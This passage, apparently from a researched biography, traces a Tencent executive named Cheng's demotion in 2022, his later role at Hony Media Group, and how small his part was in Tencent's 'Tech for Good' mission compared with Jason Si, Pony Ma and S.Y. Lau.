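Cheng lost his Tencent vice presidency about four months later. Ding reported on 1 July 2022 that Cheng and another vice president, Lai Zhiming, had stepped down. Lv (2022), in *Two Tencent VPs Are Demoted as Chinese Internet Giant Streamlines Core*, reported the same day that Tencent had asked them to step down, citing an internal circular from 30 June. This is consistent with Ding's report.

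The two accounts differ more on what else Cheng lost. Ding wrote that he was still chief executive of Tencent Pictures and chairman of Tencent's comics business. Lv wrote that both men would give up other key positions, and that Cheng's earlier posts had included Tencent Pictures and public relations. In both accounts, Cheng remained chief executive of China Literature.

A source close to Tencent told Lv that China Literature had been Cheng's real priority and his other posts were "just nominal". I doubt this was true of Tencent Pictures, because he had led it since 2015 and Tencent had given him its new direction only that February. The source may also have wanted to make a demotion sound like a routine reorganization. The claim is harder to judge for his public relations role.

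A simpler explanation is Tencent's finances. The company's profit had fallen by 51 percent in the first quarter of 2022, and it was cutting jobs in several divisions. Lai, who had built its financial technology business, lost his vice presidency at the same time, which suggests a wider reorganisation rather than a judgement on Cheng.

Cheng left China Literature in May 2023, about three years after he had spoken of staying until retirement, and Hou succeeded him. Why he left is unclear. The annual report published that April still listed him as chief executive. The company's results don't clearly explain his departure, since revenue had just fallen by 12 percent but adjusted profit was higher than in any of the previous four years.

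### Hony Media Group

While still at Tencent, Cheng also sat on the board of Huayi Tencent Entertainment, a separate company listed in Hong Kong. Huayi Tencent Entertainment's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists him as vice-chairman and an executive director, with Yuen Hoi Po as chief executive. By then the company had decided to make no new film or television investments after *Moonfall*, a Hollywood disaster film, and to focus on online health services.

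The company later planned to return to entertainment. In 2024 it issued HK$120 million in convertible bonds to a company under the investment firm Hony Capital. It took the name Hony Media Group. Hony Capital's chairman, John Zhao, became its chairman too, and Cheng became its chief executive. Its "AI + content" strategy was to use artificial intelligence to make micro dramas (series in very short episodes), animated comics and films for audiences around the world.

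The plan had brought in almost no revenue by the end of 2025. Hony Media Group reported revenue of HK$570 million for that year, but only HK$230,000 of it, or 0.04 percent, came from entertainment. Most of the rest came from Echartnow, which provides digital marketing for drug companies. The group lost HK$76 million and had HK$24 million in cash, very little for a company that wanted to build a global content platform. Its managers were still choosing which kinds of AI content to invest in.

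Cheng resigned as chief executive on 18 June 2026 but stayed on as an executive director. Hony Media Group's *Resignation of Non-Executive Director and Chairman of the Board* (2026) gives the reason as "personal work arrangements which require more of his time" and says he had no disagreement with the board. Yuen, by then the company's president, became chief executive again. Zhao resigned as chairman the same day. "AI + content" had not yet produced significant revenue.

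## Who started and promoted "Tech for Good", and what Cheng did

Jason Si started the Tech for Good (科技向善) project, Pony Ma turned it into company policy, and S.Y. Lau explained it to foreign audiences. Cheng managed Tencent's marketing and public relations when the company adopted it as its mission, but there is no clear case of him acting as its spokesman.

### What the phrase means

*Tech for Good*, a short summary by Tencent's in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, defines the idea as developing and using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose". Under this definition, companies should use new technology to benefit most people and take enough responsibility for their products and services to prevent the technology's misuse.

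Spreading the benefits is fairly easy for a company like Tencent, because a service that helps more people also tends to gain users. Preventing misuse can cost money, since it may mean collecting less data or having children spend fewer hours on its games. Tencent's *向善力* (2020), its social responsibility report for 2019, gives examples of both. The benefits include an AI sign-language translator and remote diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. To prevent misuse, Tencent assessed privacy risks before launching new products and led work on what it called the first international standard for protecting minors online.

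The two aims can also conflict. WARC, a marketing news service, reported that S.Y. Lau cited face recognition software that helps track missing children as one of Chinese companies' solid achievements. The same software can track anyone else, and the institute's definition doesn't specify who decides when that is misuse.

The mission statement that took effect on 11 November 2019 puts less emphasis on misuse. Tencent's English version of the slogan is "Value for Users, Tech for Good". A sentence below it commits the company to building social responsibility into its products, promoting technological innovation and passing on culture, helping industries upgrade, and supporting sustainable development. That sentence addresses misuse only if "social responsibility" includes it. Elsewhere in the same report, Tencent wrote that choosing Tech for Good also meant there were things it should not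 do.

### From research project to company division

Tencent Research Institute says its Tech for Good project began in 2017. The institute held an annual forum and talks with influential people, ran surveys, studied how users behaved and how technology affected society, and promoted good examples through case studies and an award. These activities placed no obligations on Tencent's own product teams.

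Jason Si (司晓), the institute's head and now a Tencent vice president, has the best claim to have started the project. CUHK Law's *Jason Si*, a biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, says he initiated it. People usually supply such biographies themselves, but the claim is believable because his institute ran the project.

Tony Zhang (张志东), one of Tencent's founders, called Tech for Good a "product ability". The institute put the remark at the top of its summary but didn't explain it. He seems to have meant that foreseeing a product's effects on people, and correcting the harmful ones, is part of the skill of making products. If so, designers and engineers are mainly responsible for Tech for Good, and a publicity department has little part in it.

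Pony Ma (马化腾), Tencent's chairman and chief executive, turned the principle into policy. In March 2019 he submitted seven motions as a delegate to China's national legislature. The most important, in Lau's view, called for technology ethics and for following the path of Tech for Good. Tencent announced the new mission that November while celebrating its 21st anniversary. *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society* (Ding, 2019) reported that the statement called on the company to apply its innovations to culture, industry and social issues. Lau had already described Tech for Good as Tencent's mission that spring, so the announcement formalized a phrase executives had been using for at least six months.

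In his message for the 2019 report, Ma wrote that Tech for Good had to move beyond talk and into code, products and services. Tencent also created an internal award that year to encourage employees to act on the mission. Nearly 200 project teams entered, and seven won. The number of entries suggests that employees noticed the slogan, but such an award doesn't prevent harmful projects.

On 19 April 2021, Ma and Tencent's other top managers announced a division for the mission, called Sustainable Social Value (SSV), in a letter to employees. It had an initial 50 billion yuan for social programmes. Tencent's *腾讯发布新蓝图，“可持续社会价值创新”成为核心战略* (2021) describes a division built from the company's charity platform and its corporate social responsibility department. Projects in fields such as education, rural development and carbon neutrality would start in internal laboratories, and mature ones would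 become separate studios. The division would not face the usual business targets, but Tencent wanted its projects to become sustainable over time instead of depending on donations.

Tencent went further in its social responsibility report for 2020, *责任升级 价值共生* (2021), calling social value the primary goal of its development as an organization. That is a large promise for a listed company. The 50 billion yuan makes it more than a slogan, although that figure was an initial commitment, not a record of spending.

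Chen Juhong (陈菊红), known in English as Caitlyn Chen, became head of SSV. She had been the vice president in charge of Tencent News. According to the World Economic Forum's *Caitlyn Chen Juhong*, she joined Tencent in 2006 after working as an editor at Southern Weekend and South Reviews. She still headed SSV four years after her appointment, when Chen (2025) argued in *When Tech Meets Social Innovation* that companies should make social innovation part of their strategy.

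Tencent has since extended the mission to artificial intelligence under the name AI向善, or "AI for good". It used the phrase in the title of its social value report for 2024, *AI向善 生态共创*. A year later, in *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, it called AI向善 the inevitable extension of Tech for Good in the age of intelligence. One of its examples is using AI to make oracle bones, which carry early Chinese writing, easier to read and find. Cheng had left Tencent's management before either report.

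### Who explained it in public

S.Y. Lau (刘胜义), a senior executive vice president and the chairman of group marketing and global branding, gave a detailed account of Tech for Good in English. He is not Martin Lau (刘炽平), Tencent's president. At the AI Everything Summit in Dubai, held on 30 April and 1 May 2019, S.Y. Lau applied Tech for Good to AI and called the result "AI for Good".

In *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, Lau (2019) wrote that AI creates opportunities but is so unpredictable that it may have unintended consequences. He concluded that neutral technology isn't enough and that people have to direct it. He said the pivotal word in "artificial intelligence" was "artificial", by which he meant human reflection and intervention. He wanted companies to ensure "algorithmic equality" when they develop products, and governments, companies, universities and users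 to govern AI together.

Lau was much more specific about benefits than about preventing harm. He said Tencent's system for locating colorectal polyps was 96.93 percent accurate, and that a team from its AI lab had come second in a greenhouse competition with its "AI cucumbers". He didn't explain how Tencent would find an unfair algorithm or when it would hold back a product. Still, he named the risks in public and proposed a general way to govern them.

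He also discussed the mission with the Financial Times and, according to WARC's summary, traced Tech for Good to the idea that goodness comes from within the individual, not from governments enforcing it. He said Tencent cared greatly about user privacy and called the European Union's data protection law "a huge inspiration". But the Chinese authorities frequently demand that WeChat censor political posts, so Tencent's principles alone don't determine what the app does.

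Ma kept using the slogan too. In 2021 he repeated it by audio link to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai while describing a project to search for new stars. Feng, in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*, noted that Ma avoided mentioning the government's crackdown on technology companies. Regulators had fined Tencent 500,000 yuan in each of five cases over merger deals. The slogan was useful at such a time, whatever Ma's reasons for adopting it. Ma (2023), in *Pony Ma*, gave a more personal reason for one project. An employee had collapsed and died on a morning jog, and Ma and some colleagues later thought of a digital system to help in medical emergencies.

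### Cheng's marketing and public relations post

Cheng's job is the best reason to think he had some part in the mission. Huayi Tencent Entertainment's *Annual Report 2018*, which the company approved on 21 March 2019, says he "manages branding, marketing and PR for Tencent Group". It is the earliest known filing to mention this job.

The date Cheng took over is unknown. Huayi Tencent Entertainment's *Annual Report 2017* still lists S.Y. Lau as vice chairman, and the following report lists Cheng in that seat. Cheng might have taken over some of Lau's duties at Tencent around the same time. But Lau still had his group marketing title in May 2019, so the board change doesn't show when Cheng was appointed.

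Cheng had therefore held the post for more than seven months when Tencent announced the mission. China Literature still listed him as responsible for the Marketing and Public Relations Department in April 2022, a few months before he lost his vice presidency. His department almost certainly helped publicize both the mission and SSV, but there is no record of what he personally did for either.

Two more senior executives also worked in his field. Guo Kaitian (郭凯天) has overseen marketing, public relations, legal affairs and public policy, among other areas, since September 2007, according to HKUST's undated biography, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. Lau's responsibilities included advertising and branding, according to Rutgers' *Seng Yee (S.Y.) Lau*.

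| Executive | Rank at Tencent | Marketing role | Date of the evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo Kaitian | Senior vice president | Oversees marketing and public relations | Undated; role from September 2007 | HKUST |
| S.Y. Lau | Senior executive vice president | Chairman of group marketing and global branding | May 2019 | Lau |
| Cheng | Vice president | Manages branding, marketing and public relations | March 2019 | Huayi Tencent Entertainment |

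None of these sources says who reported to whom. The titles suggest that Cheng ran the department, Guo supervised it, and Lau looked after the brand and spoke abroad, but this is a guess. Guo is the more likely link between Tencent's publicity and the origins of Tech for Good, because he led the formation of Tencent Research Institute and chairs it.

Cheng's public relations job was probably real, but he can't have had much time for it after April 2020, because he was also running China Literature. Two companies described it as a management job in filings over three years, and Deng's *Two senior Tencent executives step down from vice-president roles* identified him as the executive "responsible for marketing". An unnamed source told Lv that Cheng's posts outside China Literature were "just nominal", and may have been partly right about public relations. If that job was nominal, his part in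 Tech for Good was even smaller.

Even a full-time head of public relations does not necessarily devise a company's mission or become its public face, because a press department can write all the announcements for a policy that other people created and present.

### What Cheng said and did himself

There is no known speech or interview in which Cheng uses the phrase 科技向善. He may well have used it, since executives often repeat a mission statement at company events or in forewords. An occasional mention would show only that he followed company policy, not that he led it.

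Cheng's HAS Magazine essay also doesn't use the phrase "Tech for Good". The closest idea in it is his hope that technology and culture together could create "a harmonious world that respects human dignity". At the Tengyun Summit in June 2021, he called for technology to serve people's well-being. This is close to the part of Tech for Good about spreading benefits, but he was presenting Neo-Culture Creativity.

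The messages at the front of Tencent's 2019 social responsibility report are by Ma, Martin Lau and Charles Chen (陈一丹), the co-founder who started Tencent's charity foundation. Cheng's absence means little, because heads of public relations rarely sign such messages.

His biographies are more telling. At least four that appeared after November 2019 leave out Tech for Good:

- Huayi Tencent Entertainment's *Annual Report 2019*, from March 2020
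- the announcement by Maoyan Entertainment (2020), a film ticketing company, that he was joining its board
- the author's note with his HAS Magazine essay, from January 2021
- China Literature's annual report for 2021, from April 2022

These biographies emphasized Cheng's achievements. Huayi Tencent Entertainment praised his "visionary leadership" and wrote that he had initiated Pan-Entertainment in 2011, which is the clearest evidence so far that the strategy was his. Some of the texts are so similar that they probably have a common origin, so they count for less than four independent accounts. But whoever wrote them was looking for strategies to credit him with, and Tech for Good would have been an obvious one to include if he had led it.

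Cheng has a reasonable claim to have contributed to the mission through his cultural work. The 2019 mission statement includes passing on culture, and in his message for that year's report, Martin Lau listed digital conservation for Dunhuang, the Forbidden City and the Great Wall among the things Tencent did without making money. The Mogao Caves Cloud Museum fits the same description. But Cheng had proposed Neo-Culture Creativity 19 months before Tencent adopted the mission, so he didn't devise it to carry out the mission. The museum also does nothing to prevent misuse.

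In 2022, Tencent Pictures joined the Corporate Development Group, which also contained SSV. But Chen headed SSV, and the shared group didn't give Cheng a role in running it.

Cheng isn't known to have said anything specific about AI risk or governance. His HAS Magazine essay on technology's place in society doesn't mention AI. His later "AI + content" strategy at Hony Media Group had commercial aims.
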